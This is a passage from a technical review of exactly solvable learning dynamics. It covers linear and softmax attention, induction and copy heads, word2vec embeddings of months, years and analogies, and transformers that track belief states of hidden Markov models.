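The order in which the heads learn depends on the optimiser as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses the same model under spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, and finds that all heads learn at the same time.

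### Where the Gaussian assumptions enter

Nothing in this derivation requires a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged, and Λ can be any covariance matrix. But the training equations contain a second matrix, the average of Λ̂², where Λ̂ is the covariance of the N inputs in a single prompt. For the directions to separate, this matrix must have the same eigenvectors as Λ. Gaussian inputs guarantee this, since

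average of Λ̂² = Λ² + (Λ² + TΛ)/N

and the right-hand side contains no matrix except Λ.

Other inputs need not have this property. Suppose that x is (2, 4) or its negative a fifth of the time, and (1, −2) or its negative otherwise. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.6 and 6.4, so the eigenvectors of Λ are the coordinate axes. The longer inputs, ±(2, 4), all lie on the same line, which gives the average of Λ̂² off-diagonal entries of 24/N. This average therefore has different eigenvectors from Λ, although the difference shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

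The random tasks also simplify the equations, because wwᵀ averages to the identity matrix over prompts, just as C is the identity for whitened inputs. If w varied more in some directions than in others, a third matrix would enter the equations, and its eigenvectors would have to match too. Because w also averages to zero, memorising a typical w does not help the network. Zhang and colleagues saw memorisation develop alongside in-context learning when they used other distributions of w.

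The Gaussian distributions also have symmetries. Flipping the sign of the inputs along any eigenvector of Λ does not change their distribution, and rotating w does not change the distribution of w. But these symmetries, like the sign flips discussed earlier, do not help find the modes. Linear attention is therefore better evidence that closed forms need shared modes than that they need a useful group. This evidence covers only the function learned at each stage, because the timing has no closed form.

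Kunin and colleagues also apply the two-phase method to deep linear networks, where it yields singular modes, and to modular addition, where it yields Fourier modes. For addition, they represent each number by a shifted copy of a list of p numbers. The network learns the frequencies in order of their strength in that list, just as linear attention learns directions in order of variance. One-hot inputs like Gromov's don't determine an order, because all frequencies are equally strong in them.

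A suitable initialization can also keep the modes separate. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) initializes the query and key matrices as multiples of the identity. Both matrices then keep the eigenvectors of the input covariance during training, and only their eigenvalues change.

### A formula for any dataset

The results so far assume unlimited training prompts. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the whole training path for any finite set of prompts, with no assumption about how the prompts arose. They use one head, merge its key and query into a single matrix and do not train the value matrix. The output is then linear in the trainable weights, and the loss is an ordinary quadratic function of them. Gradient flow obeys

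dθ/dt = b − Aθ

where θ lists the weights, and the matrix A and the vector b come from the training prompts and the weight decay. A single symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular modes, so there is no second matrix that has to share them. A mode with eigenvalue a that starts at zero follows (c/a)(1 − e^(−at)), where c is the component of b along that mode.

The exact solution has two drawbacks. Fixing the value matrix removes the product of trainable weights that caused the plateaus, so every mode relaxes exponentially, as in a single-layer linear network. The formula also requires the eigenvectors of A, a matrix built from the entire dataset. With D = 10, there are 110 relevant weights and A is 110 × 110. The formula gives the path of the weights without training the network, but the description is at least as long as the list of weights it predicts.

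It does show when the network starts to generalise. With ten training prompts of 100 examples each, the network fitted them almost perfectly while its error on new prompts rose, but with 100 prompts, that error fell steadily. Bai and Huang assume Gaussian data only to predict the typical spread of the eigenvalues.

### From linear to softmax attention

Zhang and colleagues found in experiments that adding the softmax preserved the main pattern, with one sudden drop in the loss for merged keys and queries and several for separate ones. They have no corresponding formulas for the softmax networks.

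Softmax attention can behave like linear attention when prompts are long. If a token vector x has a score s · x, softmax attention averages the tokens with weights proportional to e^(s·x). For infinitely many Gaussian tokens with covariance Λ, that average is exactly Λs, which is linear in s. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this kind of limit to compare the training of softmax attention on finite prompts with that of linear attention on infinite ones. For most other token distributions, the average is not linear in s, so the result again depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption.

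Trained softmax heads can also combine to imitate linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that heads trained on in-context regression divide into two groups, one with positive QK circuits and one with negative. When scores are small, each attention weight is roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the score. Subtracting a negative head's output from a positive head's cancels the constant and leaves the linear term. The paper reports that the trained softmax models generalize better than linear transformers to sequences longer than those seen in training.

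### How an induction head forms

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study two-layer softmax attention. They first trained a standard attention-only transformer with 32 tokens and 32 positions to find a given item's label earlier in the prompt. When they multiplied the weights out as above, a single diagonal of large entries dominated each layer, with some noise. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second matched the query with the item the first had retrieved, and the output matrix returned the label.

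To explain why training produces this structure, Muşat and colleagues simplified the network. Their version has no value matrices, merges the key and query, and appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it. Items, labels and position markers are D-dimensional vectors drawn anew for every prompt, and all weights start at zero. The network has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64, but they prove that training uses only 19 independent numbers, whatever the value of D.

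The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items, all the labels or all the position markers leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Consider a block G of the gradient that acts on items. It must satisfy

EGEᵀ = G

for every rotation or reflection E. Choosing an E that flips the sign of one coordinate forces the off-diagonal entries in its row and column to be zero. Choosing one that swaps two coordinates forces their diagonal entries to be equal. The block is therefore a single number times the identity matrix. The clock's shifts simplified the weights of a modular addition network in the same way, but here the group is continuous and acts on the vectors that represent tokens.

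In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers, α, β and γ, became large. In the first layer, α makes each label attend to its item. In the second layer, β makes the query attend to the matching label. Finally, γ makes the output layer return that label. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three numbers, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner.

They then prove that the three numbers grow in the order γ, β, α, starting from the output end of the network. Untrained attention layers average over the context. That average contains the correct label with a weight of about 1/N, where N is the number of item-label pairs, so increasing γ already reduces the loss. Once γ has grown, matching the query becomes useful, but the untrained first layer supplies only a faint copy of each item, and the gradient of β is about 1/N². Once β has grown as well, α follows quickly.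 For large N, the time to reach ½ is proportional to N for γ and to N² for β and α, so doubling a long context roughly quadruples the time until the induction head appears. Simulations matched these results.

The restriction to 19 numbers is exact, but the evidence that three are enough is experimental. The timing result gives growth rates rather than a formula for the path, and it also assumes that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the query always refers to the last pair. The symmetry is much stronger than any in ordinary text. Words keep the same embeddings from one text to the next and differ greatly in frequency, so rotating the embeddings would change the data.

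### How a copy head forms

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer et al., 2026) studies the first half of an induction head. The network has one layer and one head, and it must output the previous token at every position. Tokens are drawn uniformly at random, and the first position copies from the last. The researchers look for the most probable attention pattern after P training sequences, given a Gaussian prior on the weights, rather than following training over time. Under the paper's scaling assumptions, finding this pattern corresponds to training with weight decay.

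Because the positions are symmetric, the attention matrix can be described as a mixture of uniform attention to all L positions and attention to the previous position alone. Softmax attention weights must sum to 1, so a single number determines the mixture. The most probable mixture minimizes an explicit function of that number, and the minimum has to be found numerically.

As the number of sequences P increases, this lowest point jumps. In the paper's example, attention stays uniform up to about 300 sequences and then switches abruptly to copying. The jump occurs because small differences in score have little effect on the softmax. If the previous token's score exceeds the others by s, and L = 25, that token receives 4% of the attention for s = 0, 10% for s = 1 and 69% for s = 4. The Gaussian prior penalises s² even when s is too small to shift much attention, so an intermediate pattern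 can be worse than either extreme. Giving the previous token half of the attention requires s = ln(L − 1), so the number of sequences needed for the jump grows like L ln²L.

Linear attention has no such barrier. The theory predicts that it starts to attend uniformly at about 23 sequences, in a sharp but continuous change, and gradually shifts towards copying at around 320. The number of sequences needed for copying to develop grows like L^(3/2), faster than for softmax attention.

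Lavie and colleagues compared the theory with networks trained by Adam, a standard optimiser, and with samples from the predicted distribution of weights. Both followed the predicted mixtures closely, except that in linear attention the samples deviated temporarily near the change to copying. All the softmax runs trained with Adam reached the predicted pattern, but some linear attention runs got stuck in worse solutions, and the comparison excludes them.

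The theory is near-exact because it assumes an infinitely wide embedding and replaces the finite training set with an average over all possible data, an approximation that is accurate under strong regularisation. It also gives the network the correct output at every position and omits the causal mask that stops language models from attending to later tokens. The researchers call a two-layer network with this mask the natural next step, because the mask and the second layer could change how abruptly copying appears.

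Lavie and colleagues argue that the softmax jump comes without warning, which would limit how well monitoring a model could help anyone anticipate new capabilities. But their result compares networks trained on different amounts of data and does not follow one network over time. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, γ grows well before the attention pattern forms, so someone inspecting the weights during training could see the first stage of an induction head before then.

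## Natural text: word statistics with approximate symmetry

The argument that exact solutions will stay rare rests partly on the premise that most real tasks have no useful symmetry group. Exchanging the words in a natural text for one another changes its meaning, but some simple language models learn only from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. Parts of that table are approximately symmetric, and a model of another part has a closed-form solution that doesn't require a symmetry group.

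### Word vectors from pair counts

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, gives each word a vector called its embedding. Training raises the inner product z of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other in the text, and lowers it for random pairs. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)) for a real pair and log(1 + e^z) for a random one. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replace both functions with their quadratic approximations near z = 0:

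log(1 + e^(∓z)) ≈ log 2 ∓ z/2 + z²/8

For a given pair of words, let P be the probability that they occur together and R the probability if words occurred independently. Adding the real and random pairs and completing the square gives, apart from a constant,

(P + R)/8 · (z − M)², where M = 2(P − R)/(P + R)

Training therefore pulls each inner product towards M, which is 0 for pairs of words that occur independently, 1 for pairs that occur together three times as often as expected by chance, and −2 for pairs that never occur together.

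The factor P + R makes common pairs count for more, and the general problem with unequal weights is computationally intractable. The researchers choose weights that cancel this factor, which roughly imitates word2vec's habit of skipping some occurrences of frequent words. They also use one vector per word, whereas word2vec trains two. Training then amounts to finding d-dimensional vectors whose inner products are as close as possible to the matrix M in total squared error. If v_k is the eigenvector of M with the kth largest eigenvalue λ_k, the solution is

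coordinate k of word i = √λ_k · v_k(i)

up to a rotation of all the vectors together. This assumes that the d largest eigenvalues are positive, which is easily true in practice. From very small initial weights, the modes appear one at a time, strongest first, along the same S-shaped curves as in deep linear networks.

This derivation assumes nothing about the text. As in Bai and Huang's model of linear attention, there is only one symmetric matrix to split into modes. For deep linear networks, reducing the problem to one matrix required whitened inputs. Here, one-hot words and the choice of weights replace that assumption.

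However, a computer has to find the modes, and the formula needs more numbers than it predicts. In the main experiment, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, M has about 50 million independent entries, while the embeddings contain 2 million numbers.

The solution is exact for the approximated loss and near-exact for word2vec itself. Karkada and colleagues trained models with both losses on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"

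| Method | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training with the approximated loss | 65.1% |
| Eigenvectors of M | 66.3% |
| Eigenvectors of log(P/R), negative entries set to 0 | 50.6% |
| Eigenvectors of log(P/R) | 8.4% |

The last two rows come from an older result that log(P/R) is the ideal target for word2vec if the vectors can have unlimited dimensions. M is close to log(P/R) for most pairs. But for pairs that never occur together, M stops at −2 while log(P/R) tends to minus infinity, so a low-dimensional fit to log(P/R) wastes most of its capacity on those pairs.

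The leading modes are easy to interpret. The top three roughly correspond to people's names, government and geography, but by the hundredth mode the researchers found no clear theme.

### Months on a circle

We need to know more about M to get a formula for the modes themselves. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months of the year occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February occur together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December.

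The paper turns this into an assumption called translation symmetry:

P = R · C̃(distance between the two months)

for some function C̃. The entries of M for the months then also depend only on distance, through another function C. This is the shift-invariant matrix of clock arithmetic with p = 12, and its modes are sines and cosines. If the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M in full, and M has no negative eigenvalues, the position of month m is

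(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 2πm/12

apart from a common scale. The first two coordinates form a circle on which each month is 30° from the next. In the next two, each step is 60°, so January and July coincide.

The amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on C. In Wikipedia, C is roughly exponential. Let the year run from x = −1 to x = 1, and suppose that co-occurrence falls like e^(−|x|/σ) with the interval x. January and April can also be nine months apart, or fifteen, so C adds up the exponential over all these intervals. Its component at n cycles per year is then an integral over the whole line:

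∫ e^(−|x|/σ) cos(πnx) dx = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)

The amplitude is the square root of this eigenvalue:

aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

This holds in the limit of many evenly spaced words, and the paper also gives an exact formula for any finite number. With σ = 1, each extra half-year of separation divides the exponential by e, and the formulas give:

| Cycles per year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude, many words | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
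| Amplitude, twelve months | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Share of variance, twelve months | 61% | 17% | 9% |

A plot of the two strongest directions therefore shows a circle. Adding a third direction bends the circle into a saddle, with January and July about 0.2 above the plane and April and October about 0.2 below it. Researchers had already seen this shape in language models and called it a "Pringle".

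Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how closely the symmetry holds in a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia. When each entry of the month table was replaced with the average for its interval, the averages accounted for 87% of the variance. In the resulting embeddings, the median step between months was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, against predictions of 30° and 60°. After rotation to align them, the predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month names were shuffled.

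The symmetry holds for the table of month pairs but not for predicting the next word, since moving every month forward by one would turn "Christmas is in December" into the false "Christmas is in January". The month vectors still form a circle because, with enough dimensions, their inner products depend only on the block of M for month pairs. The premise that real tasks lack symmetry can therefore be true of a whole task but false of a small part of its statistics.

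Storan and colleagues extend the result to any finite group, and to continuous groups such as rotations. If the pair statistics are invariant under a group, the embeddings consist of entries of its irreducible representations. Their example of a non-commuting group comes from the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales. Moving all the chords up or down by the same interval, or exchanging major and minor by turning the chords upside down, leaves the pair statistics roughly unchanged. This symmetry reduces the 300 independent entries of the table of pair statistics to 19 numbers, which account for 82% of its variance. For stars and other celestial objects in four astronomy books, where the group is the rotations of a sphere, the match with the true positions is much weaker, with an average cosine of 0.55. An ideal spherical model would be about as inaccurate with so little text.

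### Years and maps

Historical years do not wrap around. Shifting every year from 1700 to 2020 forward by one moves 2020 out of the range, so the shifts no longer form a group of relabellings. The only exact symmetry left in the idealised table is reversing the timeline, which separates odd modes from even ones but does not determine what they are.

Karkada and colleagues solve this case using a special property of the exponential function:

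(1 − σ² d²/dx²) e^(−|x|/σ) = 2σ δ(x)

where δ(x) is zero everywhere except for an infinitely sharp spike at x = 0. This turns the search for eigenvectors into the differential equation φ″ = −k²φ, up to a constant, whose solutions are again sines and cosines. The ends of the timeline determine the allowed values of k. For odd modes, the condition is

tan k = −σk

and there is a similar equation for even modes. With σ = 1, the first two solutions are k = 2.03 and k = 3.29, which correspond to 0.65 and 1.05 cycles over the whole period. The amplitude is √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), as before, or about 0.63 and 0.41. Each mode thus has a formula containing one number that a computer must find, and the derivation relies on the exponential shape of C more than on any group.

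The years should lie on an open, curved line, and they do in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The line has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years together. The researchers estimated σ from the pair counts, not by fitting the predicted curve to the embeddings.

The sines and cosines also explain why a linear probe can read a date from the vectors. The probe approximates the straight line f(x) = x with a weighted sum of waves, and the leading modes are the lowest-frequency waves. In the version that wraps around, the first ten coordinates account for 89% of the variance of x.

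The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers had to find their modes numerically. They chose the parameters of the distance function by eye. The predicted modes vary slowly across the map, and the trained models' modes look similar.

Larger models show much the same shapes. The researchers took activations from Google's language model Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is May", and found a circle of months and a curved line of years. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are also similar. For the states, the strongest mode only separated two-token names from the rest, and the researchers left it out.

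Other mismatches come from the assumptions. "May" is also a common verb, which moves its word embedding off the circle. In Gemma, the context of the prompt gradually corrects this across layers, which the theory does not cover. The real M also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the theory usually gets the overall scale of the amplitudes wrong, though their ratios and frequencies are roughly right. The entries for a month paired with itself do not fit the exponential either. This shifts all the eigenvalues of the month table by the same amount, which changes their ratios but not the modes or their order.

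### Analogies without a group

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, solve a model of text that need not have any symmetry. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute multiplies the ratio P/R for a pair of words by a factor that depends on which of the two words have it. To use invented numbers:

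| Attribute | Both words have it | One has it | Neither has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Female | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

"King" and "queen" then occur together 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio for a word paired with itself is 2.52 for "queen", 1.98 for "king", 1.68 for "woman" and 1.32 for "man". These four ratios are all different, so every relabelling of the words changes the table.

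The modes still have a formula. The table is the Kronecker product of one 2 × 2 matrix per attribute, so each of its entries is a product of one entry from each matrix, and each of its eigenvalues is a product of one eigenvalue from each. Here the eigenvalues are 2.17 and 0.83 for the royal matrix and 2.06 and 0.44 for the female matrix, which gives 4.48, 1.71, 0.95 and 0.36 for the full table. With 20 attributes, the table would have about a million rows, but finding its modes would only require solving 20 quadratic equations.

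The model also explains why "king" − "man" + "woman" is close to "queen". Relative to chance, "king" occurs with "queen" three times as often as "man" does (1.44 against 0.48), and "queen" occurs with itself three times as often as "woman" does with "queen" (2.52 against 0.84). If the other word is "man" instead of "queen", both ratios are ½. The female factors always cancel, so in embeddings built from log(P/R), the vector from "man" to "king" exactly equals the vector from "woman" to "queen".

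This case separates the two hypotheses about closed forms. Each attribute acts on the full table through its own matrix. These matrices commute and share their modes, yet no relabelling of the words leaves the table unchanged, so a closed form does not require a task symmetry. However, the result is about a model of text that real words fit loosely. Many combinations of attributes have no word, and words such as "bank" have several meanings. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies still worked well after the researchers added noise and deleted 85% of the words at random.

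Some attributes also depend on others. For example, only animals can be mammals. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to such hierarchies and connects their eigenvalues to an organisation from broad to narrow concepts.

### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from the month pairs, deleting that information should destroy it. The 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues describes such a test as removing every sentence containing two months. In the experiment, they instead set M to zero in the table for every pair of months. Removing sentences would also have changed the counts of months with other words.

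With full-sized embeddings and no negative eigenvalues, the inner products between months would now all be zero. But with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products came close to the values the researchers had erased.

The explanation is that many other words depend on the season. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that at time t its probability is

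P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over t gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ). For example, if g is a cosine wave of height 0.8, then K is a cosine wave of height 0.32. If "ski" peaks in January, it occurs with "December" 28% more often than chance and with "August" 28% less often.

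The translation symmetry now follows from a hidden variable, the time of year, and extends to all N seasonal words. In this example, the two leading eigenvalues of the table are approximately 0.16N, because every seasonal word contributes to them. The block for the twelve months has eigenvalues of 0.16 × 12, or about 2. With 1,000 seasonal words, erasing the block changes eigenvalues of about 160 by 2 at most, so the modes barely change. Korchinski and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to analogies. When they erased all the pairs that illustrate a relation, such as "king" and "queen", from a Wikipedia table, accuracy on that relation fell only slightly.

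Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation on a table with the twelve months and just ten seasonal words. The months appeared in the right order even with the month pairs still erased. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore the order. However, the researchers chose the seasonal words for their similarity to the months' embeddings, which already form a circle, so the test is less independent than it seems. Random words also helped, which is more convincing evidence, although it took more of them.

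The hidden variable explains where the symmetry could come from, but the derivation assumes that all seasonal words have the same profile g and are evenly spread over the year. Real seasonal words are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. Because the gap between the eigenvalues is large, the slowest modes can stay nearly the same despite these deviations.

### Transformer weights after a few steps

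The proofs about months and analogies apply to word embeddings, and the resemblance to Gemma has only been observed. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights of an attention-only transformer directly from natural text, but only for the start of training. The transformer represents tokens as one-hot vectors, merges the key and query matrices, and can have several layers.

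With all weights at zero, the network gives each of the V possible next tokens a probability of 1/V. The gradient of the output matrix is then a table that anyone can compile by counting:

B(i, j) = P(i) · (P(j follows i) − 1/V)

After s steps of size η, the output matrix is approximately sηB, with an error of at most 3s²η². The value matrices can grow only once the output matrix is nonzero. They are approximately ½s²η² times a product of B and a second table, Φ, which records how often each token appears anywhere before another in the text. The attention weights grow last, as s⁴η⁴. Induction heads in the model of Muşat and colleagues also grew from the output end.

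The tables contain recognisable associations. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, B links "red" to "truck", and Φ links "fish" to "pond". Comparing the tokens that come before two words also shows whether the words are interchangeable, as "happy" and "sad" are. The formulas do not require symmetry, and at this stage they are the same for every layer.

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on sequences of 200 tokens from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a step size of 0.005, the cosine between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for all 100 passes through the data. At 0.05, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

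These results go far beyond what the theorem guarantees, because its conditions allow this network only five steps at the smaller step size and none at the larger one. But the network had not learned much. Its loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. A cosine of 0.7 also means roughly half of the weights' squared norm lies outside the predicted direction.

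The researchers found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLP layers and publicly available checkpoints. They could not read the associations directly from its weights, so they compared correlations between tokens. Agreement was strong early in training but declined within the first 512 steps, starting in the earlier layers. They acknowledge that the predicted features have little effect on the text a model produces. The approximate closed form therefore describes the stage of training when a language model has learned simple word associations and little else.

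### Geometry and computation

A formula for where a model places the months does not explain how the model uses them. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. They found the circle of months in the model too, but unlike Gromov's network, which adds on a clock by rotating, the model does not rotate around the circle to get the answer. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer in the layer where the model forms the sum.

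*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that explanations based on co-occurrence describe a static geometry, usually in simplified models, while a real language model transforms its representations at every layer. The paper finds that the average effect of attention over a whole corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. This may be why these statistics shape the geometry of large models so visibly, but this average leaves out what a model computes for a particular sentence.

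## Sequences from Markov chains and hidden states

Researchers can more easily study what a model computes for a particular sentence when they wrote the random process that generates the text. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction after any sequence, so they know what an ideal network would output before they train a real one. Knowing the source might therefore allow closed forms for tasks that have no useful symmetry.

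### Hidden states and beliefs

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. In a hidden Markov model (HMM), an observer sees only the tokens that the process emits as it moves between states. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats these three steps forever. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point and sees a 1. The three steps emit a 1 with probabilities 0, 1 and ½, so there is a ⅔ chance that this was the fixed 1 and a ⅓ chance that it was the random bit. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, because a 0 always follows the random bit. The observer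 now knows the state and can predict with certainty that the next bit is 0.

In general, let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits token z and moves to state j. If the row vector η is the current belief, then after token z

new η = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ᶻ⁾)

This rule needs no symmetry. Swapping 0 and 1 in the example would give a different process, but the rule still applies.

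Many of the experiments use a family of HMMs called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, a, b and c. At each step, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, or stays put. The state it arrives in then emits its own token with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two with equal probability. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the belief starts at ⅓ for each state, and seeing an a changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). After the next move, but before the next token is seen, the belief is (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If that token is b, we multiply these numbers by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

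### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its residual stream. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner for each hidden state. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional stream closely reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the input sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce the fractal by itself.

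Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents beliefs or only next-token predictions. With the numbers above, the probability that the next token is a equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in the first state, so a linear readout of either also gives the other. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. Several of its 36 beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

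Swapping 0 and 1 throughout would turn XOR into its opposite, so this process has no symmetry under relabelling its tokens. Networks can evidently learn belief states without such a symmetry. But the result only describes what information the activations contain and gives no formula for how the weights compute it.

### Fitting Bayes' rule into attention

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, whereas an attention layer processes all positions at once and adds up contributions from separate tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, modify the rule to fit this limitation. Each token adds its own correction to the starting belief π, as if it were the only token anyone had seen:

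constrained belief = π + Σₙ (belief given only the token n places back − π)

For the sequence "a b", the b contributes (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13). The a would have contributed (0.27, −0.13, −0.13) when it appeared, but it now contributes only 0.55 times that because the state may have changed since. The constrained belief is (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), compared with the exact belief of (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

The factor 0.55 is 1 − 3x, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix T, which gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states. A token n places back counts for (1 − 3x)ⁿ as much as the current one. Every contribution is therefore a number that depends on distance times a vector that depends on the token, which is also the form of an attention head's output. Piotrowski and colleagues assume that a linear map can recover the constrained belief from the stream after attention, and derive what the parts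 of the head must look like. They compared these predictions with a one-layer transformer trained at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6:

| Part | Prediction | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Attention to a token falls by a factor of 1 − 3x per step, whatever the tokens are | Close match |
| OV vectors (what each token contributes when attended to) | Three directions, towards the corners of the triangle | Close match |
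| Length of the OV vectors | Shorter at positions that get more attention from the next position | Close match |
| Token embeddings | Parallel to the OV vectors | Parallel, but with the wrong sign at the first two positions |

These predictions relate the parts of the head to each other but do not determine every weight. They also are not derived from the equations of training, and Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent reaches this solution.

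The constrained beliefs closely matched the network's activations after attention for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually became less accurate outside this range. The formula also departs from Bayes' rule when tokens are very informative. With α = 0.6, a long run of a's brings the exact belief in the first state to 0.82 and the constrained belief to 0.93. With α = 0.9, the constrained belief would be 1.59, which is not a probability. In the trained network, the MLP layer converts the constrained beliefs into values close to the exact ones, but the researchers have no formula for this step.

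The theory also predicts that one head is not enough when x is greater than ⅓. In that case 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's contribution must change sign with every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the network needs two heads with opposite OV vectors, one for even distances and one for odd. Networks with two heads formed the right geometry at x = 0.5, but networks with one head did not.

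### The symmetry of Mess3

Mess3 is itself symmetric, because permuting the three hidden states and the three tokens in the same way leaves the process unchanged. T therefore has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, which gives it only one eigenvalue besides 1. Because of this, a single decay rate describes the whole attention pattern.

Suppose instead that T has the rows (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Its eigenvalues other than 1 are 0.7 and 0.3. Evidence that separates the first state from the other two is multiplied by 0.7 at each step, while evidence that separates the second from the third is multiplied by 0.3. A token's contribution can therefore change direction with distance, and a single head with a fixed OV vector for each token cannot reproduce this change.

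The general formula of Piotrowski and colleagues has one term per eigenvalue of the transition matrix T. T must be diagonalisable, but it doesn't have to be symmetric under any relabelling. They tested the formula only on Mess3. A process with two hidden states would be a useful further test, because its transition matrix has only one eigenvalue besides 1 even if the process has no symmetry.

The restriction to attention also simplifies the algebra. The exact rule multiplies a different matrix for each token. In Mess3 these matrices do not commute, since "a b" and "b a" lead to different beliefs, so they cannot share a full set of modes. The constrained rule needs only powers of T, and a single diagonalisable matrix always has a full set of modes. The modes therefore separate in the part of the network that has a formula, and the rest, which has no formula, has to make up for what that separation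 leaves out.

### Estimating the source from the prompt

A network trained on one HMM can store the source in its weights. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) instead draw a new source for every sequence, so the network has to estimate it from the prompt. Their sources are Markov chains of order k, in which the next token depends on the context, meaning the previous k tokens. With k = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, there are 25 contexts, each with its own probabilities for the next token.

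They build a two-layer attention-only transformer by hand that extends the induction head to longer contexts:

1. In the first layer, k heads copy the tokens 1, 2, …, k places back, so every position holds a record of its own context.
2. In the second layer, one head compares the current context with the context of every earlier token. For each place r where the two agree, it adds a number βᵣ to that token's score.

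The softmax exponentiates the scores into weights, and a token's predicted probability is its share of the total weight. For example, let k = 2 and choose β₁ and β₂ so that each matching position triples the weight. Suppose one earlier context matched in both positions and led to c, two matched in one position and led to a, and three did not match and led to b. The total weights are 9 for c, 6 for a and 3 for b, so the network predicts c with probability 50%, a with 33% and b with 17%. With very large values of β₁ and β₂, only the full match would count and c would get 100%, which is too confident after one example.

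A beginning-of-sequence token is another way to avoid overconfidence. The second-layer head gives it a score κ, and its weight is shared equally among all possible next tokens. This has the same effect as adding a small constant to each token's count.

### One prior with a formula and one without

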